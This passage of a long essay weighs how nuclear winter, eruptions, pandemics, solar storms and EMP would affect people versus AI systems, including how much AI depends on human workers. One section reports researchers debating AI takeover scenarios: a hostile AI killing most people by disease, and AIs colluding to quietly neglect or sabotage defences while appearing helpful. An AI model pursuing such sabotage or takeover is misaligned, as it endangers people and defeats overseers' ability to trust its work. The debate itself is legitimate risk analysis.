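The best-known estimate of how many people would starve comes from a 2022 study of six possible wars. For each war, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers added a fixed amount of soot to the upper atmosphere in a climate model. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soya and wheat, and ran another model for sea fish. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, after stored food had run out, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

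| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

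The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

In the worst case, roughly 80% of humanity would starve, based on the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. Sunlight over the world's cropland would fall by about three-quarters, and temperatures there would fall by up to 14.8°C. Three to four years after the war, crops would supply about 90% fewer calories. Even the smallest war studied would cut calories from crops by 7% over five years, a larger fall than any since records began in 1961.

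The last column assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If countries instead shared food evenly, households wasted none and people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The survival of 2.5 billion people could therefore depend on trade and diet. With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food for everyone however it was shared.

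The modellers left out some things that would ease the famine, such as hardier crops and greenhouses, and others that would worsen it, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites research by Blouin, Jehn and colleagues on the collapse of industrial production in countries hit by nuclear weapons. That collapse would make fertiliser scarcer and cut off spare parts for machines.

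Soot would also damage the ozone layer and let more ultraviolet light through. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. The deaths would continue for about a century, because exposure raises a person's risk for life. Far fewer people would die this way than the 255 million who might starve after a similar war. Ultraviolet light ages the plastics in solar panels and outdoor cables, but it would not harm machines indoors.

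### How much soot would rise

The famine estimates depend on how much soot rises too high for rain to wash it out. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts them with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that a nuclear war would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. Critics replied that Reisner's team had simulated a fire in an area with too little to burn.

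The 2022 modellers cite huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where winds carried it around the world for months. This is good evidence that smoke can keep rising after it leaves a fire. However, those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 as much as the smallest war in the table, and they provide little evidence of how much soot a burning city would make.

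In 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review lists what researchers still don't know. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, rubble may burn differently from standing buildings, and rain may wash out more or less of the soot than researchers assume in their models. The committee thought that countries at war were more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them.

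Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the table. If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, this scenario would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than the worst scenario for a war between India and Pakistan. This estimate is rough because a warhead that hits a missile silo produces far less soot than one that hits a city.

The National Academies committee, which did no modelling of its own, concluded that the uncertainties compound at each step, so no one can precisely quantify the outcome of a given war. But less soot would mean both better harvests and more solar power, so the dispute is mostly about how bad the catastrophe would be, and much less about whether people or machines would suffer more from the loss of sunlight.

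### Food that needs little sun

People could still produce some food with little sunlight by growing mushrooms on dead wood, farming seaweed, turning crop waste into sugar in converted paper mills, feeding natural gas to edible bacteria and making fat from paraffin wax. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets made from such foods after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot. It notes that nobody knows how much industry and trade would survive. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes the screening of a red maple leaf concentrate for toxins.

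These foods take a lot of energy. Varne, Blouin and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production*, estimated how much of the world's total energy supply it would take to feed everyone on each of them:

| Food | Share of world energy supply |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | About 10% |
| Fat from paraffin wax | 17% |
| Seaweed, mostly for drying it | 21% |
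| Bacteria that live on natural gas | 31% |
| Vegetables under electric lights | About 1,300% |

Indoor farms with electric lights could feed only a small number of people. There would be enough energy to make foods that require less of it, but people would have to build most of the industry for them within about a year, before the stored food ran out. Countries might not manage this after a nuclear war.

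### Solar and wind power under dim skies

Varne and colleagues also estimated how the same soot would affect renewable electricity. They used a climate simulation of a war between NATO and Russia to compare sunlight and wind at existing solar and wind farms with normal conditions. In the first full year after the war, solar output would fall by 74% and wind output by 41%. Both would take 10 to 11 years to recover.

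Wind would weaken because it comes from differences in how strongly the Sun heats different places. The power in the wind depends on the cube of its speed, so a small drop in speed is enough to cause a large loss:

(1 − 0.16)³ ≈ 0.59

In other words, winds only 16% slower would account for the 41% loss.

In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, solar farms would keep at most 20% of their usual output and wind farms around 65%. In the tropics, solar farms would keep about 45% and wind farms about 40%. These figures come from a single climate simulation and leave out smaller effects, such as ice on turbine blades and the slightly higher efficiency of cold solar panels.

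Today's electricity supply would survive the loss of sunlight itself fairly well. Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and wind 8.4%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The expected loss is therefore:

(8.7% × 0.74) + (8.4% × 0.41) ≈ 9.9%

Hydropower output would also fall if rivers froze or monsoon rains failed. Varne and colleagues expect it to decline less than wind and solar, though they did not model it. Dams supply roughly 14% of the world's electricity, so if they lost half their output, the total loss of electricity would rise to about 17%. Crop production, measured in calories, would fall by 90%.

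Data centres get most of their power from sources that don't need the Sun. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy supply for AI*, puts coal at about 30% of their electricity, renewables at 27%, gas at 26% and nuclear at 15%. In the United States, gas supplies more than 40%, and in China, coal supplies nearly 70%.

Machines that relied on their own solar panels would be much worse off. The 2-kilowatt machine in the earlier thought experiment, which normally needs about 30 panels, would need about 115 at the average loss and at least 150 in most of the northern hemisphere. Varne and colleagues estimate that a new panel would take 3 to 12 years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, compared with 1 to 4 years normally. A machine population that ran on solar power might therefore have to stop growing until the sky cleared.

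Cold weather would make data centres easier to cool, because they could use outside air for more of the year. When that air was too cold, they could mix in warm exhaust air. Sites that cool by evaporation would have to keep their pipes from freezing.

Power stations may cope less well with the cold. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas froze gas wells, pipelines and power-plant equipment built for mild winters. Operators had to cut power to millions of homes and came within minutes of losing the whole grid. A nuclear winter could bring worse cold, lasting years, to many places with similar equipment. Engineers could insulate the equipment, but only if they had the materials and enough food.

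### One and a half per cent

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives their consumption in 2025 as 485 terawatt-hours. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports a figure for world demand from the research group Ember, 31,779 terawatt-hours. The share is:

485 ÷ 31,779 ≈ 1.5%

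In principle, the world could lose 98% of its electricity and still have enough for every data centre. The 9.9% loss from dim skies would leave about 59 times as much as they need.

The true share may be larger. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) counts 788 terawatt-hours for the same year, about 2.5% of Ember's total. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) puts the share at 2%. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' consumption to nearly double by 2030, to around 3% of world demand. Even at 3%, the data centres could still run on a very small remnant of today's supply.

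### Who would get the electricity

But electricity left over in one place may be no use in another. A dam in Brazil could not power a data centre in Virginia, even if the data centre had survived the blasts and electromagnetic pulses. Most data centres are in countries likely to be at war. The 150-million-tonne scenario includes attacks on the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Countries outside the United States, China, Europe, Japan and Korea account for only about 10% of data-centre electricity use, according to the International Energy Agency.

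Operators of a damaged grid also can't simply send its remaining power to the most important customers, because they first have to cut off the others without unbalancing the grid. They would have some time to respond to soot, which would darken the skies over days and weeks, but bombs would destroy power stations all at once. AI data centres could make a small surviving grid harder to run, because their demand can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

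Power stations also need people to run them. Operators whose families were starving would probably leave to look for food, and replacements would be hard to train if most of the experts had died or fled.

A determined government could feed these workers. In the 150-million-tonne case, there would be enough food for about 1.4 billion people. If 30 million workers sustain today's AI systems, feeding them would take about 2% of that food, or about 9% if each had three relatives to support. But the workers live in many countries, and those countries would have stopped trading even food. It seems unlikely that any country would reserve rations for foreign chipmakers.

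Survivors would also want the electricity for themselves. By Varne and colleagues' figures, growing enough mushrooms to supply one person's 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 could therefore grow enough calories for about 260 million people. This is not a practical diet, since each person would have to eat nearly seven kilograms of mushrooms a day, but the comparison shows why a country short of food might switch off its data centres. It might keep a few to run communications, forecast the weather or organise rationing.

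Competition for power would be fiercer in a world that ran entirely on renewables. Varne and colleagues estimate that such a world would have 153 exajoules of energy in the first year after the war but would need 163 for heating, cooling, water and the present food system. Efficiency savings and wood fires might close the gap, but little would be left for anything else. The switch to clean energy therefore makes AI more vulnerable to nuclear winter, unless countries keep plenty of nuclear, geothermal or hydroelectric power.

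A data centre that kept its power would still have to run without new chips. At the 9% annual failure rate used earlier, about 39% of its chips would still work after ten years, when the sky would have nearly cleared. Some AI systems could therefore outlast the nuclear winter if people were there to repair the pumps and power supplies.

### After nine in ten have died

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, leaving 800 million survivors. She expects hunger and fighting to reduce them to somewhere between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions, but thinks extinction within a generation is "very unlikely".

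Her main reason is that some places would suffer less. She cites models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the northern hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the southern. Farming would probably remain possible in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and central Africa. The 2022 modellers also found that Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, but warned that many refugees might arrive there.

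Survivors would also have what Rodriguez calls a *grace period*, in which they could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish. These supplies would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, but they could feed a much smaller population for up to a decade. By then, most of the soot would have fallen out of the air.

She uses a simple calculation to show how pessimistic somebody would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose only 8 million people were left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group had a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of losing every group would be:

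0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% risk of failing, the chance would be 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would fail so often.

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but a nuclear winter would reduce sunlight for all of them. Rodriguez says that if the groups' fates are linked, extinction is more likely than her figures suggest. She spent only two or three hours on whether survivors could farm in a nuclear winter, and she describes her work as a first step. Her argument that conditions would differ greatly between regions seems stronger than her exact odds.

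In a harsher case, a war and biological weapons kill 99.99% of people and leave 800,000. She still thinks extinction is "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Today's AI systems would stop running long before that. Even if tens of millions of people survived, that is only about as many as now keep AI running, and most of them would be farming or fishing. If Rodriguez's estimates are right, humanity would probably survive the catastrophe, but AI systems would probably be left only as stored copies.

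### Volcanoes and asteroids

A very large volcanic eruption would block sunlight mainly with droplets of sulphuric acid rather than soot. The droplets usually fall out within a few years, whereas soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises higher, so it stays up longer. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, New England had a "year without a summer", and farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed. An eruption many times larger could cause famine around the world.

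Volcanic haze also scatters light instead of absorbing it. Scattering most affects concentrated solar plants, because their mirrors can focus only direct sunlight. Kumler and colleagues point out that ordinary solar panels can also use scattered light. Varne and colleagues note that tilted panels may still lose a disproportionate share of their output, so their results for soot apply only roughly to an eruption.

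Simulations of a deliberate, much thinner haze of this kind suggest that other effects would offset some of the loss. Carbon Brief's *How solar geoengineering could disrupt wind and solar power* explains that tropical clouds would thin and let more light through, and that cooler air would make solar panels more efficient. It is unclear whether either effect would matter much after a giant eruption.

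The most important difference is that an eruption would not involve a war. Ash would damage the surrounding region, where it could clog air filters, break roofs and, when wet, short-circuit power lines. Elsewhere, power stations and chip factories would be intact and their workers alive. Countries could keep trading, which might save billions of people if the loss of sunlight was no worse than in the 47-million-tonne case. Data centres would then have a good chance of running throughout. If countries hoarded food instead, the machines would gradually lose their workers, as they would in a nuclear winter.

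An asteroid or comet impact could also fill the sky with soot, dust and sulphur. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide, and around three-quarters of all species died out. The sky may have been too dark for plants to grow for up to two years. Solar panels would produce almost nothing in that much darkness. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of that size that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next century. People would have less warning of a comet.

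With years of warning before an impact, people could stockpile food and fuel for power stations, or possibly deflect the object. Machines would need less preparation than people to get through two years of darkness, because a nuclear plant can run for well over a year on one load of fuel, while the world normally keeps only a few months' food. But if everybody starved during the second year, today's machines would stop within days or weeks of losing their last operators.

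The loss of sunlight directly harms people much more than machines, because people can't go ten years without food. It threatens today's AI systems mainly by starving the people who maintain them. A self-sufficient machine population would not have this weakness. If it ran on solar power and lost 74% of that power, it could switch off most of its computers and restart them as the light returned.

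## Pandemics

A pandemic would harm people and leave equipment undamaged, so it is the clearest case of a catastrophe that machines would withstand better than people. But as long as people run the equipment, a disease can stop it by keeping them away from work. According to *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015), a planning note from the US Department of Homeland Security, a pandemic affects infrastructure through the people who operate and supply it rather than directly. The effect on machines would therefore depend on how many workers were absent, for how long, and whether they came back.

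### How many absences the services could bear

DHS repeats a 2006 federal recommendation that employers plan for up to 40% of their staff to be absent for up to two weeks. Flu pandemics typically come in waves of six to eight weeks, with several months between them, according to *What if We Have a Flu Pandemic?* (2015) by ASDWA, which represents America's state drinking-water officials. ASDWA suggested that water utilities run exercises to test whether they could operate with 35–40% fewer staff.

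The US government's infrastructure modelling centre, NISAC (2008), simulated several flu pandemics. In the scenario with the worst staff shortages, fear kept many people at home and absences peaked at 28%. The landline telephone network's damage rate rose only from 0.27% to 0.28%, because the remaining repair crews worked overtime. Congestion was a bigger problem, as so many people called from home that 14% of local calls failed at the first attempt. NISAC warned that mobile and internet connections might behave differently.

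Railways coped much worse. A 14% absence rate lasting six weeks was enough to cause critical problems at most major rail yards. Many American coal plants get their fuel by rail, and a stock of 45 to 60 days would only just outlast such a disruption. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, urged coal plants to keep their usual pre-summer stocks all year and wanted miners to get priority for vaccines and antiviral drugs.

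After a storm, utilities often borrow repair crews from their neighbours. NISAC found that this would help much less in a pandemic, because most American counties would peak at about the same time, 10 to 11 weeks after the start.

A plant can also lose all its specialists in a particular job while most of its staff are still at work. If three people can do the job and each has a 40% chance of being away, the chance that all three are away is 0.4³, or 6.4%. A plant with 100 such jobs would have about six that nobody could do. The real number might be higher, because colleagues who work in the same room can infect each other.

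### Living at the control room

NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 staff of New York State's power grid operator volunteered to live in trailers at two control centres during COVID-19, for eight weeks from 23 March 2020. Thirty-one were grid operators, and the others were two managers, two maintenance staff and two caterers. Families could visit on Thursdays but had to stay outside the gates.

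The day shift worked at one site and the night shift at the other. According to NYISO, each shift had seven operators, and a maintenance worker sterilised the control room before the next shift arrived. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* reports that operators would have been difficult to replace because the job takes months of training.

A few infections could therefore have caused a serious shortage. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, recommended in *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* that everyone who worked a shift with an infected operator quarantine at home. If New York had followed that rule, one infection on each of three crews would have left ten of its 31 operators, four fewer than it needed to run two 12-hour shifts a day. PJM also suggested a separate "dirty"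 control room, where infected staff without symptoms could keep working.

National Grid, a utility company, housed 200 control-centre staff at work for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. This seems a good way to protect a few specialists, but the staff still depended on people outside. At one of the New York sites, they lived on frozen pies and macaroni cheese until fresh food supplies improved.

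Other services had more trouble. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations. Most data centres struggled to keep enough operators and technicians, as they had before the pandemic. Outages caused by a lack of power were 69% higher in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, though absent workers may not have been the reason.

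More than 70% of the data-centre outages in one survey were related to human error. Mulhall and colleagues therefore worry, reasonably, about tired, short-staffed teams. But fewer staff also means fewer people to make mistakes, and Microsoft's underwater servers ran well with no staff on site.

COVID-19 was a fairly mild test of how much AI systems depend on people. It killed well under 1% of the working-age people it infected, so nearly all absent workers returned to their jobs.

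### The chip shortage

The chip shortage that began in 2020 came mostly from changes in demand rather than absent workers, so it is weak evidence that a pandemic can cut off the supply of new machines. People who had started working from home bought laptops and other electronics, while carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the spare capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait, and worried buyers lengthened the wait by ordering more chips than they needed.

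Two events in early 2021 made the shortage worse. A cold spell in Texas cut power to chip factories in Austin, and a fire damaged a Japanese factory that made chips for cars. Trade restrictions had also led some Chinese companies to stockpile chips. Worker absences had the greatest effect in Malaysia, where outbreaks and lockdowns in mid-2021 closed or slowed plants that package and test chips.

The industry shipped a record number of chips in 2021, so the shortage arose mainly because demand had grown faster than output. The shortage is therefore poor evidence of how well chip factories would run if a large share of their engineers died.

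### Protecting workers in a worse pandemic

Mulhall and colleagues consider an "extreme pandemic", in which a virus is both very deadly and very easy to catch. No modern country has been through one, but the Ebola outbreak in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 gives some idea of how fear of infection can reduce food production. The disease was very deadly, and although it infected only a small share of the population, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people were afraid of catching it.

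Against a virus that spread like measles and killed like the 1918 flu, ordinary disposable respirators would not be enough for people working indoors. They would need reusable rubber respirators or hoods with powered air filters. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many of these the United States would need in the first three months, and how many it could find quickly:

| | Respirators | 90% range |
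|---|---|---|
| Needed for 27 million vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In hospital, military and national stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Stockpiles plus those held by shops, manufacturers and other employers | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

The country could equip only about one worker in five, and even the highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of need. Counting fewer workers as essential would still leave a shortage. In a letter, NIAC (2007), a council that advised the US president on infrastructure, put the number of critical workers at nearly 17 million.

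However, the national stockpile could probably protect the people needed to make and deliver more respirators. This would take about 270,000 respirators, and the stockpile has about 440,000.

Reusable respirators are cheap compared with the harm they could prevent. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, 33 million would cost about $1.65 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that organisations receiving federal money for emergency preparedness keep at least one respirator for every critical employee.

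Chip factories would probably not be a priority. In the smallest workforce that Mulhall and colleagues consider, half of essential energy and telecoms workers stay at work, but only 10% of workers in critical manufacturing do, excluding those who make protective equipment. Three months without new chips would do little immediate harm to AI systems, which would lose about 2% of their processors at the 9% annual failure rate used earlier. Losing the factory workers permanently would do far more harm.

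### One survivor in ten thousand

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

The survivors would be widely scattered. If the disease killed the same share of people everywhere, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor and a city of ten million would have 1,000. Greater Tokyo would have about 3,700, which might be enough to start again if they could find each other and enough food. But people who had survived only because they had never been exposed to the virus might risk their lives by joining the others.

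Deaths would probably be spread unevenly. A remote island that closed its harbour in time might lose nobody, and Vermeer's team thought such isolated communities would be the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Clusters of survivors would improve humanity's chances because families, skills and food supplies would still be together.

Clusters would help today's machines much less, because their workers have to be in particular places. If 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, in line with Cotra's guess, an evenly spread disease would have these effects in a world of eight billion:

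| Share of people killed | Survivors | Trained workers left | Share of all survivors needed to fill 30 million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 billion | 29.7 million | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4 billion | 15 million | 0.75% |
| 90% | 800 million | 3 million | 3.75% |
| 99% | 80 million | 300,000 | 37.5% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 3,000 | More than everyone |

The machines would be in serious trouble at death tolls well below the one in the last row of the table. If half of humanity died, there would still be plenty of people to recruit, but the survivors would have to train 15 million new workers while equipment broke down. If 99% died, keeping the machines running would take more than a third of all survivors, a total that includes children and the very old, when most adults would be needed to grow food.

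If a pandemic killed 99.99% of people, the survivors could fill fewer than 3% of the jobs even if all of them worked. The chance that any of New York's 31 live-in operators would survive is about 0.3%.

The number of AI systems could fall to match the surviving workforce, but some of the work needed to keep them running would not shrink in proportion. A chip factory needs many of the same specialists whether it makes a thousand processors or a million. A few survivors might keep a hydroelectric dam and a room of servers running for perhaps a decade or two, until they ran out of parts. Humanity could probably recover from this disease in principle, but today's AI systems could not maintain themselves.

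### If the machines needed nobody

The result reverses if the machine population is self-sufficient when the same disease strikes. The machines would lose no labour, and their power stations, mines and chip factories would keep working. The disease would leave 800,000 people alive, but the machines could continue operating even if it killed everyone.

Automation would have to be almost complete before this happened. If 30,000 human specialists were still essential, for example, only about three would survive, and the machines would eventually fail unless robots or newly trained survivors could take over the vacant jobs.

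Full automation could also make people safer. Mulhall and colleagues describe a cycle in which losing water and electricity leads to more infections, which leave more workers absent and cause more utilities to fail. Robots could break that cycle by running the waterworks and power stations while people stayed at home, and they could also transport food and medicine.

Survivors of a much deadlier disease could benefit even more, since they would not have to rebuild industry by themselves. But this assumes the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, would help. A hostile AI that no longer needed human workers could let the survivors starve.

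### Clean air against a hostile AI

Better defences against disease would reduce AI systems' advantage over humans. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, has one ending in which a hostile AI kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly through disease. Buterin objects that in the scenario the AI gains extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they were.

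Buterin's proposed defences include air filters, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected and look for unknown viruses in the environment. Ordinary PCR tests can't detect unknown viruses because they search for known genetic sequences. Buterin also hopes for treatments that strengthen the immune system and that people could make locally.

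He suggests that better air might cut transmission to a quarter, early warning to a third, and even a crude boost to the immune system by another third. Together, these would reduce it by a factor of:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so the disease could not keep spreading. Buterin's overall range is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and at tenfold each person with measles would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so the disease could keep spreading.

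These factors are rough guesses, and they apply only where people install and use the equipment. Mulhall and colleagues think safe workplaces would probably need at least ten times as much clean air per person as today's best standards provide. Germicidal ultraviolet light is "close to nonexistent" in workplaces, according to *Protecting against vital worker shortages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

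Buterin thinks an attack by a hostile AI would be extremely dangerous even with these measures, but that a high chance of even partial failure might deter the AI from attacking. This argument seems strongest for an AI that still needs human workers, because a partly failed attack could wreck its supply chain. The main risk to a self-sufficient AI would be retaliation from the survivors.

Buterin's defences also work only if the hostile AI does not control local security everywhere, cannot disable the defences by hacking them, and cannot persuade people that the defences are unnecessary. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that the world would meet such conditions. He expects power to be too concentrated by then, perhaps with no trustworthy AI to help people defend themselves.

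Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people had planned for. If the best AI systems all worked together against us, they could also fail to develop a crucial defence, or deliberately make a poor one.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the world, thought people might catch an AI neglecting important defences by asking human experts for the most promising ones and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could work visibly on many good projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would then disagree about whether the omissions were suspicious.

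They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AI systems six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lead matters less when both an AI takeover and the defences against it require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Kokotajlo agrees that slower AI progress would leave more time for defence.

Demski's worry about sabotage applies to some defences more than others. A hostile AI might be able to tamper with networked sensors or a treatment it had designed, but it would find it harder to sabotage rubber respirators already in a warehouse or simple ventilation fans installed years earlier. Neither respirators nor fans would help if the AI used drones or cut off the food supply, and Buterin accepts that his arguments about disease do not cover small killer drones.

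Yudkowsky doubts that people will build the defences in advance. He points out that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in protection against the next pandemic. The American respirator figures, published five years after COVID-19 began, support his point.

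## Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, radiation and direct attack

Catastrophes that damage equipment directly, and harm people mainly through the loss of that equipment, are the most likely to stop machines and leave people alive. A solar storm or a nuclear explosion in space could black out a large region without directly hurting anyone on the ground, and a drone can wreck a data centre while the city around it keeps functioning.

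### Currents from the Sun

Normal grid current reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second. The current that a geomagnetic storm drives through a power line changes so slowly that it behaves like a steady current in one direction. This current magnetises the iron core of a transformer until, for part of every cycle, the core can't hold any more magnetism. The excess field leaks into the surrounding metal and heats it. The transformer also draws more reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage.

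EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund) has studied nuclear pulses, which induce similar currents, and describes effects ranging from voltage collapse to overheated transformers. After a voltage collapse, most equipment still works and operators can usually restore power within hours or days. Burnt-out transformers are much worse because replacements take so long to obtain. The EMP Commission, a panel that advised the US Congress on electromagnetic pulses, warned in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) that some critical grid components ordinarily took up to a year to obtain. Large transformers now often take two years or more.

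The largest solar storm on record, in 1859, severely damaged telegraph networks. In March 1989, a weaker storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours. The May 2024 storm was the strongest in two decades, but only about 70% as strong as the 1989 storm on a standard index. Grid operators had warning and took precautions, and there was no large blackout. The storm did disrupt satellite navigation, which stopped some American farmers' self-steering tractors during planting.

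A repeat of 1859 would be a harder test. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, put the magnetic disturbance in 1859 at two to three times that of 1989. Experts disagree widely about what such a storm would do today:

- In 2012, the body that sets North American grid standards thought the most likely worst outcome was a voltage collapse, with power back in hours or days.
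- A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of blackouts lasting between 16 days and two years.
- The engineer John Kappenman estimated that a storm of roughly this size could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk and cut off over 130 million people, with full recovery taking four to ten years.

The main disagreement is about how many transformers would overheat, which nobody can test on a working grid.

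Castellanos and colleagues cite estimates of 2–12% for the chance of such a storm in any decade. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one would be between:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% and 1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

A solar storm that took down the grid would barely affect a data centre's chips, because it induces large voltages only in long conductors. But the data centre would depend on its diesel generators until the grid recovered.

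### Cables and satellites

Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents. Their glass fibres need no electricity, but light fades along them, so each cable has amplifiers at regular intervals and a copper conductor to power them. In 2021, the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned that a severe solar storm could burn out these amplifiers and split the internet into separate parts. New cables take two to three years to build.

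Castellanos and colleagues at Google think the cables would survive. They compared about a month of voltage readings from four ocean cables with magnetic measurements near the shore, and found that the voltage rose almost in proportion to the magnetic disturbance. Long cables did no worse than short ones, apparently because seawater shields the deep sections. A transatlantic cable picked up about 300 extra volts in 1989. They estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 would add just under 1,000 volts, while one of the Atlantic cables they studied has about 6,000 volts to spare.

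This extrapolates a long way from mild storms, and the 1989 reading is the only check for strong ones. Mecozzi (2022), in *Effects of geomagnetic field perturbations on the power supply*, calculates that the voltage depends on the size of the magnetic change and not, as the Google engineers assume, on how fast it happens. He finds that some existing cable systems are more prone to outages than others. But an outage is much less serious than burnt-out amplifiers. The Google engineers expect that a storm strong enough to overload the power supplies would only shut them down, and that staff could then restart them by hand. They see the loss of the grid on land as the main danger to the internet.

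Satellites are more exposed. A storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows anything in low orbit. In February 2022, a minor storm brought down about 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites that SpaceX had launched the day before. Charged particles can also corrupt a satellite's memory or damage its circuits. Neither people nor today's AI systems need satellites to survive, but machines that had moved into orbit to escape trouble on the ground would face these storms without the atmosphere's protection.

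### A fast pulse and a slow one

The pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion has three parts. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, gives these strengths for the worst-affected place on the ground:

| Part | Strength | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (fast) | 50,000 volts per metre, rising within 2.5 billionths of a second | Can damage electronics, directly or through cables that act as antennas |
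| E2 (intermediate) | 100 volts per metre | Similar to a nearby lightning strike, with little expected harm to the grid |
| E3 (slow) | Tens of volts per kilometre | Can overheat transformers or collapse the grid's voltage |

For comparison, American planners use a peak of 8 volts per kilometre for a once-in-a-century solar storm. The slow pulse could be several times stronger, but transformers would have less time to overheat because the pulse lasts minutes, while a solar storm can last a day or more.

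In the best-known test, in July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon called Starfish Prime about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, street lights went out, burglar alarms rang and a telephone link between islands failed. Radiation trapped in space disabled several satellites over the following months. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan that year damaged a long telephone line and reportedly set a power station on fire. The mild damage in Hawaii is only weak evidence of how a modern city would fare, because the equipment of 1962 had few of the delicate chips that now control power, water and communications.

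The EMP Commission and EPRI have drawn very different conclusions about what such a pulse would do to the United States:

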